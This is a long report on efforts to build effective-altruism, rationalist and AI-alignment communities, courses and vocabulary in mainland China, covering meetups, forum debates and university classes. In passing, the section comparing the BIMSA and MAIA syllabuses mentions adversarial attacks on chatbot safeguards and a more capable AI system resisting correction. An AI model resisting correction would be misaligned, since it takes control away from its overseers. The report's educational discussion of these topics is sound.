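There is much less evidence of a citywide EA group in Shanghai. The 80,000 Hours career guide on China mentioned a meetup in the city, but no account of who attended or what they did has been found. The meetup may have been a regular group or only a few dinners.

A student living in Shanghai later looked for a local group to join and concluded that China had none. The student spoke Chinese and English, had followed EA for two years and often read the EA Forum. In a post there, the student asked for someone to help start a national group, preferably someone with more experience and some contacts among Chinese effective altruists. The group would recruit members, then offer introductory courses in Chinese and translate important texts. The student already knew one or two EA people in China but wrote that they "don't seem very available".

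The post has no visible date, but one reply links to a 2023 comment, so at least part of the exchange took place that year or later. The NYU Shanghai fellowship ran in the same city at around that time, though it may already have stopped. If it was still running, it was a course for that university's students, and its advertising did not use the words the student would have searched for. Keeping a low profile helps a group avoid trouble but also makes it harder for the people most eager to join to find it.

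Readers responded coolly to the proposal. One commenter, writing in Chinese, was sad to see how many had voted it down and guessed that Todd's article was the reason. Another offered to talk privately. A third advised running the group as independently of the global organisation as possible and giving it plenty of "Chinese characteristics", and thought officials might even welcome utilitarianism if nobody associated it with Western politics. The advice about independence was sound, since the link to Oxford had been an obstacle at NYU Shanghai.

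One exchange was about what a Chinese version of EA could draw on. The commenter writing in Chinese, who had noticed that MacAskill and others cited mostly European philosophy, planned to read Mozi and asked what else to read. Someone, apparently the student, replied that they could not think of a Chinese equivalent of effective altruism. They argued that most Chinese people looked after their own families and seldom thought about donating to charity, and suggested reading modern writers such as Lin Yutang and Lu Xun to understand the difference between the cultures. Todd had wanted a movement developed from scratch for China. The bilingual student was willing to attempt this, but had few local people to work with and no obvious texts to start from. It is not known whether the student ever found a co-organiser.

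Someone from outside had a similar experience in 2023. In *question about contacting eas in china*, they asked for a web page listing active chapters and their contact details. They had found a directory of Asian groups, but it listed none in China. One reply recommended going through connections and named a suitable person, whose name has since been removed for privacy. This works for people who already have connections, and the Shanghai student had few.

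The anonymous mainland group that raised money on Manifund suggests that there was more activity than these searches could reveal. In a campaign from about 2024, its organisers received $3,934 of the $70,000 they had asked for, and they spent it on salary. In a final report on Manifund's *ChineseEA Communities* page, they said they had since published a significant amount of writing in Chinese and held more than ten events, in person and online, with a typical attendance of 50. That would be four times the size of the NYU Shanghai cohort, but nobody outside the group can check the figure, and 50 people listening to an online talk is a much weaker sign of commitment than nine finishing an eight-week course. The organisers don't name a city, so there is no basis for identifying the group as the missing Shanghai one.

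Vegans of Shanghai, a networking platform, is better documented. It received money from an EA fund but was not an EA group. It told ACE, which evaluates animal charities, that this funding was its biggest milestone and allowed its founder to work on the platform full time. The team set up a parent company for the platform and ran two online vegan challenges across the city. It had a single cause, a legal form and a paid leader, none of which the student fellowship had.

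### The plan for international high schools

Around August 2024, a forum post proposed EA clubs in China's international high schools, which prepare students for universities abroad, as a way around the university rules. At least one of its authors attended such a school. They said they had decided against university clubs because the government watched those more closely. They also thought international-school students posed less risk of lock-in, since they read English and were more likely to have a Western perspective. They gave no evidence of how closely anyone supervises either kind of club.

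The plan relied on demand for activities that look good on an American college application. The authors estimated that 80 per cent of affluent international students hired a private admissions counsellor, at a cost of over a million yuan during high school. They disliked some of the charity work students did for their applications, such as a few days of teaching in a village school, which they considered useless to the children and even exploitative. An EA club would offer the same leadership roles and certificates but direct the effort and money towards better causes.

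They estimated that 100,000 students a year went abroad from international schools. If each family gave 100 yuan, EA charities would receive about $1.4 million, which they said could save 250 lives. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate depends on every family donating. If one in a hundred did, the total would be $14,000, enough to save two or three lives at the same rate. That might still justify a student club, but it would not be a major source of funds.

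The incentive is a bigger weakness. Students who join for a certificate have a reason to leave once their applications are in, and the plan itself predicts that many would care more about a credential than about changing careers. The plan would therefore mainly raise money, with a small chance of finding future researchers. All the organisers would also be replaced every few years, as each class graduated and went abroad. This turnover might matter less for AI safety, because graduates could join existing groups at their new universities.

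The NYU Shanghai founder replied that the strategy was particularly risky and pointed the authors to the retrospective. The authors had already acknowledged that a bad first impression could set EA back for years, and answered that others were spreading similar ideas in China anyway. They planned to survey students and test a curriculum in their own club before offering it to others. They had not yet opened the club when they wrote.

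### Peking, Tsinghua, Fudan and Duke Kunshan

No EA chapter is documented at any of these four universities, but the search was limited. One search in Chinese for a chapter at Peking University found nothing, nor did one in English for a chapter at Duke Kunshan, a joint university near Shanghai. No search was completed for Tsinghua or Fudan. Peking University bars student societies from joining overseas organisations, which makes an openly affiliated chapter there unlikely but is little evidence about private reading groups.

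In December 2025 the EA Forum's *All Groups* directory listed no group in mainland China. It listed NYU's groups in New York and Abu Dhabi and the one at the University of Hong Kong. It also listed groups in Tehran, Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, so a restrictive government doesn't by itself prevent a group from being listed. But the directory omitted EA Hong Kong and the Duke group that had advertised its fellowship in 2021. Absence from the directory is therefore weak evidence that a group doesn't exist, especially for groups that prefer not to be listed.

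Duke Kunshan does have a club for a cause that EA groups often take up. Students founded Plant Futures DKU in 2023 to promote plant-based food for the climate and animal rights, and they help run the campus garden. It is one of more than 50 active student organisations there, which the student affairs office funds and supports, according to Duke Kunshan University's *Clubs & Organizations*. A club focused on plant-based food is easier to explain to a supervising office than one that compares all the world's problems. A student at such a university who cared about AI safety might have had better luck proposing a club on that subject alone.

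## Rationalist readers and online communities

Rationalist writing could reach Chinese readers without any organised group, because LessWrong and related blogs are free and anyone with good English can read them on their own. The number of such readers is unknown. There is little organised activity on record. Volunteers translated part of a very long Harry Potter story, readers advertised occasional meetups, some people talked on a closed forum, and one tiny group, funded by its founder, tried to do alignment research.

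It is unclear whether the central rationalist text, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning known as the Sequences, has been translated into Chinese, or how people discuss it on Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site. Someone searching in Chinese could probably answer both questions quickly. Concordia AI (安远AI), a Beijing-based organisation working on AI safety and governance, has a Zhihu page, which a commenter linked to under *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, but the link is not evidence of who reads the page.

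### The Chinese translation of a Harry Potter story

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is fan fiction that Yudkowsky published online in instalments between February 2010 and March 2015. It has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words. In this version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and he learns science at home.

Yudkowsky meant HPMOR to teach. On the *More Info* page of the story's website, he writes that a rationalist hero should excel by thinking in ways that readers can follow and adopt. He sends readers who want to know what Harry knows to the Sequences, and asks anyone who learned something to blog about the story or tell their friends. Fans could do this without anyone's permission, and it was nearly the opposite of what Todd later advised for China.

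The same page credits the Chinese version to 17 people, nearly all under obvious pen names. One is "Draught of the Living Death", a potion in the original books, so at least some of the translators were probably Harry Potter fans first. The volunteers had reached chapter 26, about a fifth of the way through, or some 140,000 words of English if those chapters are of average length. But the French and Italian versions had each reached chapter 101 with a single credited translator, so the long list of Chinese names may only mean that many people tried a chapter and stopped.

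The Chinese translators may have translated more chapters since then. The Russian, French and Italian entries all end at chapter 101, which suggests that much of the list dates from before the story finished in 2015. If the Chinese entry is equally old, fans were translating rationalist fiction into Chinese at least three years before Todd told the movement to wait.

Some of these readers were still in touch years later. In early 2019, a Chinese HPMOR group helped produce a Chinese version of an invitation to a LessWrong meetup in Shanghai, which appeared on Lofter, a Chinese blogging site. This is the best available evidence that the HPMOR translation led to any further activity.

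Searches found no reviews of the story by Chinese readers. One commenter on *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* wrote, apparently about the translation, that it had "pretty good reviews and some discussions", but gave no link.

### Would it attract researchers or put them off?

The argument over HPMOR took place in the comments on that post in 2023. The post's pseudonymous author, Lao Mein, writes as a Chinese person living in China. Lao Mein had seen someone propose a Chinese translation of HPMOR as a "moonshot idea" for AI safety and begged readers never to translate it.

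Lao Mein argued that AI safety doesn't need help from HPMOR or rationalism. Coworkers who heard about AI risk found the idea interesting rather than strange, and said they would consider changing jobs if a company working on it paid well. In Lao Mein's view, HPMOR, as a story about wizards, only gives engineers a reason to find the subject embarrassing, and rationalism as a whole is "extra baggage". Asked why HPMOR in particular would be received so badly, Lao Mein replied that it was impossible to explain to someone without the cultural background.

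Other commenters pointed out that many English-speaking readers also find the story embarrassing, yet it still brought many people into the rationalist community. A story that most people dislike can be a good recruiting tool if the few who love it are the people the community wants to recruit. One commenter wondered why Chinese reactions would vary less than Western ones, and suggested that Lao Mein might be living in a bubble.

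In the most useful reply, a commenter argued that HPMOR is worth the trade-off if the people who enjoy it are also the people AI safety needs, and if everyone else would have dismissed the subject anyway. The commenter thought both conditions roughly held in the West, where technical people and fans of this kind of fiction overlap heavily and the public already expects computer experts to be a bit odd. If Lao Mein was right about China, many good engineers there would listen to a plain argument about AI but not to one that came with fan fiction.

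A commenter who appeared to know China well took a position between the two. They found HPMOR both embarrassing and "glorious", and thought it selected well for its target audience in either language, but they saw almost no value in translating it to build an alignment field.

Several people argued that alignment research needs unusually careful reasoning, so a field that recruits without any rationalist teaching will fill up with people who make no progress. This is a fair reason to teach people to reason well, but doing so doesn't require a novel. One commenter, who thought the Sequences "wildly inappropriate" for China as written, suggested concentrating on forecasting, cognitive biases and ways of increasing human intelligence. Another wanted Yudkowsky to write something new for readers of Chinese web novels.

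Nearly everyone argued as if the decision had not yet been made, although volunteers had probably translated those 26 chapters years earlier. Lao Mein had looked through the Chinese forums and worked among the sort of people the story was supposed to repel, but did not describe anyone who had lost interest in AI safety after reading it. The supporters did not name any Chinese researcher the story had drawn into AI safety, either. Both effects may have been too small to notice.

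Where readers find the story probably matters more than whether it exists in Chinese. It might well put off an engineer who finds it on the reading list of an AI safety course, but it can't put someone who finds it on a fan-fiction site off a career in alignment they weren't considering. The sensible approach is to leave the translation to fans and keep the story off the syllabus.

Lao Mein was also right that AI risk could get attention in China without rationalism. One commenter had given an interview on the subject to 三联生活周刊, a Chinese magazine, and reported more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. WeChat publishers can choose which comments to display, so the views are better evidence than the comments. Another commenter had written an article on existential risk from AI with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and a Chinese academic newspaper published it in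 March 2023. The commenter said the newspaper approached them after seeing their article in *Time*.

### Meetups in four cities

LessWrong readers have arranged to meet in Shanghai since the site's early years, with long gaps. *Shanghai Less Wrong Meetup April 30th 2pm*, which gives no year, announces a gathering at a Starbucks near Zhongshan Park. Someone in Hong Kong who had recently got three readers together there believed it would be the second LessWrong meetup in Asia. In *Meetup : Shanghai Meetup*, also undated, the host planned a short talk on cognitive biases and had heard from two other people who meant to come. The host promised to have *Thinking, Fast and Slow* on the table. That book came out in 2011, so the post dates from 2011 or later.

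The organiser of a LessWrong meetup planned for Shanghai in 2019 knew of none held there since about 2012. The exploratory session was to last seven hours and cover topics including AI safety and cryptography. It was scheduled for the second day of the Chinese New Year holiday, when many residents would have been away with their families.

Most of the later evidence comes from Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander that many rationalists read. Twice a year he publishes a worldwide list of meetups for his readers. The spring 2022 list, *Spring Meetups In Seventy Cities*, includes Beijing. The autumn 2025 list, *Meetups Everywhere 2025*, has only one city in mainland China, Shanghai. *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* has four, compared with five in India. A search found no autumn 2026 list.

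| Date | City | Planned setting |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April, year unknown | Shanghai | Starbucks near Zhongshan Park |
| Undated, 2011 or later | Shanghai | Restaurant, with a talk on biases |
| 6 February 2019 | Shanghai | Borrowed venue, 2pm to 9pm |
| 24 April 2022 | Beijing | Café in an art museum |
| 27 September 2025 | Shanghai | Zhongshan Park |
| 3 April 2026 | Beijing | Bookshop café |
| 11 April 2026 | Chengdu | Writers' club |
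| 2 May 2026 | Shenzhen | Outside a hotel |
| 23 May 2026 | Shanghai | Zhongshan Park |

None of these announcements gives an attendance figure for a mainland meetup, and an announced meetup may have drawn no one. The organiser in Baghdad, on the same spring 2026 list, had tried to host several times before and nobody had turned up. The nearest place with an attendance figure is Hong Kong, where Bolingbroke (2024), in *Hong Kong Hong Kong*, put the usual attendance at 12 to 15.

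Beijing's readers don't seem to have kept a group going. The city was on the list four years earlier, but the 2026 host, who was anonymous and organising for the first time, had "zero idea if there are nonzero ACX readers in Beijing". Alexander asks hosts to bring a sign reading "ACX MEETUP". The Shenzhen host was willing to hold one up outside a hotel, while the Beijing host chose a table with a paper aeroplane on it, perhaps to be discreet or perhaps just as a joke.

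The Shanghai group looks more settled. The same contact name and park appear in autumn 2025 and spring 2026, and the group has a WeChat chat, but newcomers have to email the host or ask on Discord, a foreign chat service, to join it. *Shenzhen, China—ACX Spring Schelling 2026* (2026) describes an event expected to be bilingual but mainly in English. These meetups are useful to people who already read an American blog, many of whom may be foreigners or have studied abroad. A student who reads only Chinese would be unlikely to hear about them.

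### The Tianxia forum

Lao Mein claimed in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* to have looked through China's EA, rationalist and AI safety forums and found mostly expatriates and people living outside the country. By this account, most posts were in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. When someone asked for links, Lao Mein named only the Tianxia forums, which were invite-only and mostly expatriate, and added, "I should probably dig deeper to find native Chinese discussions." The claim is therefore weak evidence about Chinese-language discussions elsewhere.

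Tianxia (天下), literally "all under heaven", is an old Chinese term for the whole world. The forum shares its name with the Tianxia Fellowship that Todd praised in 2022, but Lao Mein did not explain how the two were connected or say how many people used the forum.

In a closed forum, members can ask basic questions without embarrassing themselves in public, get frank feedback on a Chinese term, and share job openings. They also have some control over who sees their names, although any member can take a screenshot. For people who already belong, the forum could replace the campus noticeboard and the careers office.

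An invite-only forum is poor at finding new people. The student in Shanghai who searched for a local group could not have found it. Members also tend to invite people like themselves. If a hypothetical forum has 40 members, 30 of them expatriates, and each member invites one person, with nine in ten invitations going to someone from the same background, the forum doubles in size but the expatriate share falls only from 75 to about 73 per cent. To change the mix, organisers would have to give local members most of the invitations or run something open alongside the forum, such as a course taught in Chinese.

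### CSAGI and the problem of changing world models

CSAGI was a small independent group that Zhu Xiaohu founded to work on alignment. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, Lao Mein claimed that it was the only group in China doing technical alignment research. Someone replying on the group's behalf said it was working on the "ontological crisis" problem.

An AI system's goal refers to things in the system's model of the world. If the system replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not contain those things, and it becomes unclear what would satisfy the goal. For example, a household robot might have the goal of keeping a lamp on. In the robot's first model, the lamp has two states, on and off. Later the robot learns about wiring, voltage and brightness. Thousands of states in the new model clearly match the old "on", but a lamp that flickers too fast for the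 eye to see doesn't cleanly match either old state. This ambiguity matters little for a lamp, but much more for a goal that mentions people or harm.

CSAGI's approach drew on model theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies how statements in a formal language relate to the structures in which they are true. The approach treats the robot's goal as a statement in an old language and looks for a statement in the new language that is true in the corresponding situations.

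Lao Mein remembered Zhu also mentioning reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, and bisimulation, an exact test of whether two models behave alike. Each state in one model must be paired with a state in the other that is the same in every respect that matters. If one state in a pair can lead to a new state, the other must be able to lead to a state paired with that new one. A goal can be transferred safely between two models that pass this test. The group did not explain in its short comment how it would handle the difficult cases, where the models only nearly match.

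The group was short of money. According to Lao Mein, the founder was paying for everything himself and could not navigate Western nonprofit funding. Chinese members of the EA movement had not funded him either, and Lao Mein guessed that each side was waiting for the other to make contact. In its own comment, the group blamed its slow progress on a lack of funding and "restricted intellectual resources", and promised to share work when it was ready. Someone then asked whether the group had approached "China EA people", who had apparently said they would be interested in funding it.

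If that was true, one introduction might have been enough. The sums were modest, since Lao Mein considered $50,000 to $100,000 a year high pay in China for someone with a PhD in the field. A domestic donor would also have avoided the legal limits on foreign funding, which Lao Mein didn't mention.

CSAGI's website had been down for some time when Lao Mein wrote in April 2023, so a student who heard of the group could not easily have contacted it. The discussion does not show whether the suggested donors gave any money. It ends with a link, posted without comment, to a LessWrong post whose title begins "AI Safety Through Operational Physics". If someone from CSAGI posted the link, the group or its founder may have kept working on AI safety, but it is unclear whether CSAGI survived.

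## Chinese-language alignment courses, reading groups and fellowships

Applicants to the Tianxia Forum must already have spent about 20 hours or more on global priorities research and existential risks, according to its application form. They must also either speak at least moderately fluent Mandarin or spend at least a fifth of their working time on China. These rules exclude Chinese students who are new to alignment but can admit foreign policy analysts who speak no Mandarin, which may partly explain why Lao Mein found mostly expatriates there.

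A course in Chinese could have supplied the 20 hours. Mainland students could learn from lectures, a long survey paper and technical classes, but a full course modelled on the English-language ones, with applications, weekly discussions and a final project, is much harder to confirm. No count of applicants or finishers has turned up for any Chinese-language alignment course, even from an organiser, and no syllabus has turned up for the Tianxia Fellowship, which Todd praised in 2022.

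### Concordia AI's lecture series

The best account of early teaching is in the forum thread *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions*, apparently from 2022, in which jskatt asked about openings for Chinese students and professionals. A research analyst at Concordia AI, which another commenter called Concordia Consulting (安远咨询), replied that the organisation had recently finished the first lecture series on AI alignment in China.

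The analyst named six speakers, all of whom worked in Britain or the United States: Rohin Shah, Max Tegmark, David Krueger, Paul Christiano, Brian Christian and Jacob Steinhardt. Christian had written *The Alignment Problem*, and most of the others were machine learning researchers. To advertise the lectures, Concordia also translated several English-language alignment texts into Chinese.

The organiser is the only source for these details. An employee would know who spoke but could not easily rule out an earlier seminar at some university, so "first" is best read as the first that Concordia knew of. The analyst did not give dates, the number of lectures, the audience size or the titles of the translations, and did not mention admission criteria or a final assignment.

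The analyst saw a gap in China in goal specification (stating correctly what a system should aim for). Many Chinese AI safety researchers worked on robustness (making systems behave reliably when their inputs are unusual or hostile) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), but fewer worked on this. Lectures by well-known foreign researchers are a reasonable way to interest such people in a related problem, since they already know the mathematics. The lectures are less useful to a second-year student, who needs someone to answer basic questions every week.

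Todd had wanted a group of about 100 people before any written materials, and there is no sign that Concordia waited for one. But the risk of lock-in was probably smaller for technical alignment texts than for a general introduction to EA, because technical texts usually define their terms and readers can check them against the English.

### Was there a Chinese AI Safety Fundamentals?

jskatt had asked specifically for a Mandarin equivalent of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the English course that many newcomers to the field take, and suggested that someone translate the curriculum. In early 2023 the English course consisted of eight weeks of reading and small online discussions followed by a four-week project, at about four hours a week. The first eight weeks alone would have covered the Tianxia forum's 20 hours with 12 to spare.

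One commenter in the thread thought translating this course was much more urgent than translating general material on doing good. A reader of 80,000 Hours who wants to do good has to come to like EA, then to think alignment is important, and then to want to work on it. If half the readers dropped out at each of those three steps (an invented rate), 125 out of 1,000 would be left. The commenter added that even they would find few structured ways to learn about alignment in Mandarin, and perhaps none.

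A short search found no page confirming that Concordia, the obvious organisation to fill the gap, ever ran a Chinese version of the course. The search reached few Chinese-language pages, and groups in China often recruit through WeChat, so it could have missed several cohorts.

Running a local version of the English course would have been feasible. The course's organisers offered their resources, how-to guides and a one-to-one call to anyone who wanted to do so. They also offered facilitators, who lead the weekly discussions, an optional £800. A mainland organiser could have used the reading list for free, but taking money from a foreign nonprofit would have raised the same legal problem under the overseas NGO law as any small grant.

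Any figures that appear for a Chinese cohort could be compared with those for the English course. In *AI Alignment June 2024 retro*, BlueDot Impact's organisers report that 67 per cent of participants attended the eighth session and 50 per cent completed a project. They rated 56 per cent of the submitted projects as high quality. At those rates, a cohort of 30 would have 20 people at the eighth session and 15 completed projects, about eight of them high quality. These figures also come from the organisers, who graded the projects themselves.

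AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course* advertises introductions to recruiters and a network of more than 2,000 alumni, which a translation could not have reproduced. Most of those contacts are probably outside China and work in English. Chinese graduates of a Chinese-language course would have needed introductions to laboratories and companies on the mainland, and someone in the country would have had to build those connections.

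English speakers in China could apply to the original course. Letian Wang argued in 2018 that the most likely recruits already read English, while jskatt suspected that most Chinese people did not speak it. Both can be right, since a student at an elite university may read a technical paper in English comfortably but say very little in a two-hour discussion with native speakers. Discussing the English readings in Chinese would have suited such a student and taken far less work than translating the syllabus.

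### The Swarma Club's reading groups

The Swarma Club (集智俱乐部) is a Chinese community that studies complex systems, such as brains, networks and markets. It ran a reading group on AI safety and alignment with Concordia AI, but no page about the group was found, so its dates, topics and attendance are unconfirmed. The club has published the programme for a reading group on a related subject, which shows how that group works.

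集智俱乐部 brought together six researchers and graduate students from universities in San Diego, Beijing and Macau to start the group, called "AI by Complexity". They wanted to find out whether ideas from physics and the study of networks could explain large AI models and help design better ones. At the opening session, which lasted just over three hours, five of the six founders and a guest from Fudan University gave talks of 25 or 30 minutes on subjects such as reinforcement learning and the claim that intelligence is a form of compression. The last 20 minutes were for discussion.

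An English-speaking organiser would call this a lecture series, since talks took up 160 of the 190 minutes. This format can accommodate far more people than a discussion group. The club reported that over 100 people had joined the group's online community before the first session, but did not say how many attended or stayed to the end.

If the safety group followed the same pattern, its membership would be a poor guide to how many people learned the subject. The group would have been a good way for students to find out which Chinese researchers worked on alignment and to hear them speak in Chinese.

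### Peking University's survey and website

In autumn 2023, researchers at Peking University and their colleagues released *AI Alignment*, an English-language survey of the field that they meant to be comprehensive and suitable for beginners. A companion website offers tutorials and collections of papers, and a 21-page version of the survey appeared in the proceedings of a Chinese computational linguistics conference in Taiyuan in July 2024.

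The survey can serve as a syllabus. It divides the field into forward alignment, which means training a system to pursue what people intend, and backward alignment, which means checking whether the training worked and governing the system accordingly. Forward alignment includes the study of what happens when a system meets conditions that differ from its training. A robot trained to fetch a cup that is always on the left side of the table may learn "go left" instead of "fetch the cup", and will then fail when someone moves the cup. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. One remedy is adversarial training, which means deliberately training the system on difficult cases. Backward alignment covers safety evaluation, interpretability, checks on whether a system respects human values, and the rules that governments, companies and outside bodies apply.

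The material is organised around four principles: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). They came from a team led by Yang Yaodong, according to *LLM Safety Alignment Center*, a project page from Peking University's innovation centre in Shanghai. The syllabus therefore treats loss of control as the opposite of controllability, a property engineers can aim for, which is easier to introduce to a computer science class than a story about human extinction.

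Searches found no timetable or audience figures for alignment lectures at the university. The website has no admission rule and no class to finish, so it cannot replace a course for everyone. BlueDot's participants said the discussions helped them understand the material, meet people and keep up with the work. A list of papers offers none of that help. Its authors set up a public page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where readers could ask questions. A website can also stay online after its founders leave the university.

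### A Beijing class compared with the English course

The most fully documented mainland class took place in April 2025 at the Beijing Institute of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (BIMSA). *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025), a listing from Tsinghua University's Qiuzhen College, gives the dates as 16 to 25 April, with sessions on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays from 9.50am to 12.15pm. That makes five sessions and about 12 hours of teaching. The class was meant for graduate students and technical professionals with experience of machine learning and language processing. The listing included the room number and the online login, so anyone who read it could attend in person or remotely.

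With no Chinese edition of AI Safety Fundamentals to examine, this class gives the best available comparison between what a mainland institute taught as safety and what the EA tradition teaches. Nobody presented it as a translation of that course, and its description is in English. BIMSA's *Safety of Large Language Models* lists the lectures. The English column below comes from MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group that a student organisation at MIT ran in summer 2026.

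| Place in the syllabus | MAIA, 2026 | BIMSA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine learning basics, at the student's own pace | How language models are built |
| 2 | AI trends and forecasts | How developers train them |
| 3 | Outer alignment | Detecting hallucinations |
| 4 | Inner alignment | Adversarial attacks |
| Also covered | Threat models, technical approaches, policy | Aligning models with human intent and values |

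Both syllabuses begin with how the technology works, though MAIA's students learn this on their own and BIMSA's short course gave it two lectures. MAIA's students then consider how soon AI might match people at most tasks, before studying outer alignment (how to give a system a goal that captures what its designers want) and inner alignment (whether the trained system has adopted that goal or a different one). BIMSA's students instead learned to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements from a model, and studied adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave.

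Alignment appears in both, but the BIMSA description does not mention forecasts, policy or loss of control. A student could learn to break and repair a chatbot's safeguards without encountering the argument that a more capable system might resist correction. That is a sensible choice for 12 hours with engineers, but the class is a poor substitute for the English course if the aim is for people to choose alignment careers because they think the stakes are enormous.

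On the mainland, the description of NYU Shanghai's *AI Series*, a bilingual online mini-course, begins with the question of how critical AI safety is to humanity, then turns to bringing finance, education, law and engineering into the discussion. The University of Hong Kong's *CCAI9003 Artificial Intelligence* addresses the risk more directly. It teaches students that rapid progress in AI poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity, and also covers alignment, governance and ethics. The course belongs to the Common Core, the general-education part of the university's degrees, so students can earn credit for studying these arguments, whereas a mainland EA group had to discuss them without a room.

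### Translating the vocabulary

Chinese writers usually translate "alignment" as 对齐, the software menu term for lining up text. It is short and neutral, without the political overtones that Todd disliked in 有效利他主义. But it doesn't indicate what should line up with what, so teachers have to explain that in the first class, much as they do in English.

Most of the technical terms carry over well into Chinese, judging by a translation of a post by Google DeepMind's safety team (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024). The translation appeared alongside the English text on a personal blog on CSDN, a blogging site for programmers. It renders mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model by its internal workings) as 机制可解释性 and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work is too difficult or extensive for people to check directly) as 可扩展监督, both nearly word for word. The blog is evidence of which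 terms were in circulation in 2024, but not of which ones Concordia taught.

The translation of "existential risk" was worse. It used 存在风险 in a phrase meant to describe technical work on existential risk from AI. But 存在 is also the everyday verb "to exist", so most readers would take AI系统存在风险 to mean simply that AI systems have risks. They would miss the reference to human extinction and see no sign of an error. Todd had worried about a translation that reminded people of zombies, which any reader would notice. A course would be more likely than a website to catch this less obvious mistake, since someone in the discussion would eventually ask why ordinary risks needed a special team. A term such as 生存性风险, built on the word for survival, avoids the misreading.

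"Loss of control" is easier to translate, because Chinese speakers already use the ordinary word 失控 for a skidding car or a spreading fire. It makes a vivid lecture title, though perhaps too vivid for a department to approve. "Values" needs more care. NYU Shanghai's English text refers to "human values", but the Chinese version refers to the 核心价值观 (core values) of human society, the same phrase used in the official list of core socialist values. A Chinese student who hears that AI should align with core values may think the state has already decided what those values are.

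### What 安全 does to a course title

The most common word, 安全, is also the hardest because it means both "safety" and "security". English roughly uses "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from enemies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes a February 2025 meeting of the Communist Party's Politburo that placed AI within the national security framework. The English account also mentions public security, production safety, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity, and the Chinese term for each contains 安全.

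A course called AI安全 could be about at least three things. A programmer might expect to learn how to stop hackers from stealing data or tricking a model, and a company's compliance officer might expect rules about what a chatbot may say. Someone who had read Stuart Russell would expect a course on keeping advanced AI under human control. *亦正亦邪大模型* (2024, roughly "Large models, both good and evil"), the introduction to a Chinese computing journal's special issue on large models, refers to unprecedented 安全风险, which could reasonably be translated as "safety risks" or "security risks".

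Official usage of 安全 tends to emphasise present-day problems. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China's first national standards on "AI security" concentrate on current harms instead of emerging risks from the most advanced systems. Concordia AI translates 安全 as "safety" in the newsletter's name and as "security" in this item, and both are correct.

The ambiguity probably helps organisers enrol students and get approval. Employers already pay for security skills, and a supervising office can hardly object to a subject that the Politburo has endorsed. But in the first session, some students find that they have signed up for something else. Adding a word makes the title more specific. Machine learning students will know what to expect from 安全与对齐 ("safety and alignment"), which is part of the team's name in the DeepMind translation. 前沿 ("frontier") indicates the most advanced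 systems, as in 前沿人工智能安全与治理, which Carnegie Council (2024) used in the Chinese text of an interview with two of Concordia's leaders.

The same ambiguity can mislead anyone counting AI safety courses in China, so syllabuses are a much better guide than titles. A search for AI安全 will return a lot of cybersecurity training, and including it all would make the field look much larger than it is. English names can mislead too. Someone had apparently suggested the Chinese Association for AGI in answer to jskatt's question, but a commenter who ran its website through Google Translate found that it seemed to be about making AI more capable.

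### Why engineers sign up

A technical course is useful even to students who don't worry about extinction or want to join a movement. They learn to fine-tune a language model, attack it and measure how often it fails, and employers will pay for those skills. Spending eight weeks comparing charities and causes may change someone's life, as some of the NYU Shanghai participants suggested, but the benefit is much harder to explain to a parent or a recruiter.

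The institution's name also matters. A student invented the title "NYU Shanghai Arete Fellow" for a group the university never approved. A class listed on a Tsinghua college's website needs no explanation, even without a certificate, and the rules for student societies don't apply to it. Concordia has a similar advantage as an established body, and its founder appears under his own name in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

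The reading also gives students a route into a laboratory. A student who works through the Peking University survey can go on to BeaverTails, the same team's dataset, which labels answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. That leads readily to Safe RLHF, the team's training method. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then adjusts the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a set limit. Someone who reproduces that result has a reason to write to the team and something to show it. An EA chapter could instead introduce students to people in Oxford, which was what worried the committee in Shanghai.

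Chinese institutions also fund this work. In 2023 the National Natural Science Foundation of China invited proposals for six projects worth 500,000 yuan each, and its six suggested topics included aligning large models with values and safety. Each grant was about as large as the sum the anonymous community organisers sought on Manifund. Six grants are very few for a country of China's size, but they gave professors a respectable reason to take on students interested in alignment. No comparable public grant for effective altruism is on record.

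Senior scientists had already helped make the subject respectable. The Concordia analyst pointed to a 2021 article by Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two members of a committee that advises on national AI policy. The article discussed the risks of general AI and drew on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of AI, also endorsed the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*. An organiser who wanted a department's support could cite these scientists instead of a foreign charity.

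All this makes it easier to attract participants, but people who come to learn a skill may use it in any job. Companies that sell chatbots have to deal with hallucinations and adversarial attacks, and will happily hire graduates who can help. The analyst's complaint about robustness and interpretability suggests that China's safety researchers had already drifted toward commercially useful work. A chapter attracts a few people who care a great deal about large risks but may lack technical training. Many more trained people come to a class, but they may not share that concern.

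Larger classes can make up for some of that. If only one in 50 students on a technical course came to consider an AI safety career seriously, against one in 12 at NYU Shanghai, a class of 100 would still produce two, and they would already be able to do the work. The one in 50 is a guess, and nobody has published a follow-up of a mainland class that would give a real figure. An organiser could raise the share with little effort by spending one session on why some researchers fear losing control of AI, then inviting interested students to a small reading group.

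### Courses that teach outsiders about China

Some teaching on "AI safety and China" was for people outside China. In 2023 the China & Global Priorities Group, a remote network, ran a six-week discussion group on AI and China. The readings became the basis of the China x AI Reference List, which four compilers published in February 2024 and updated in June 2025.

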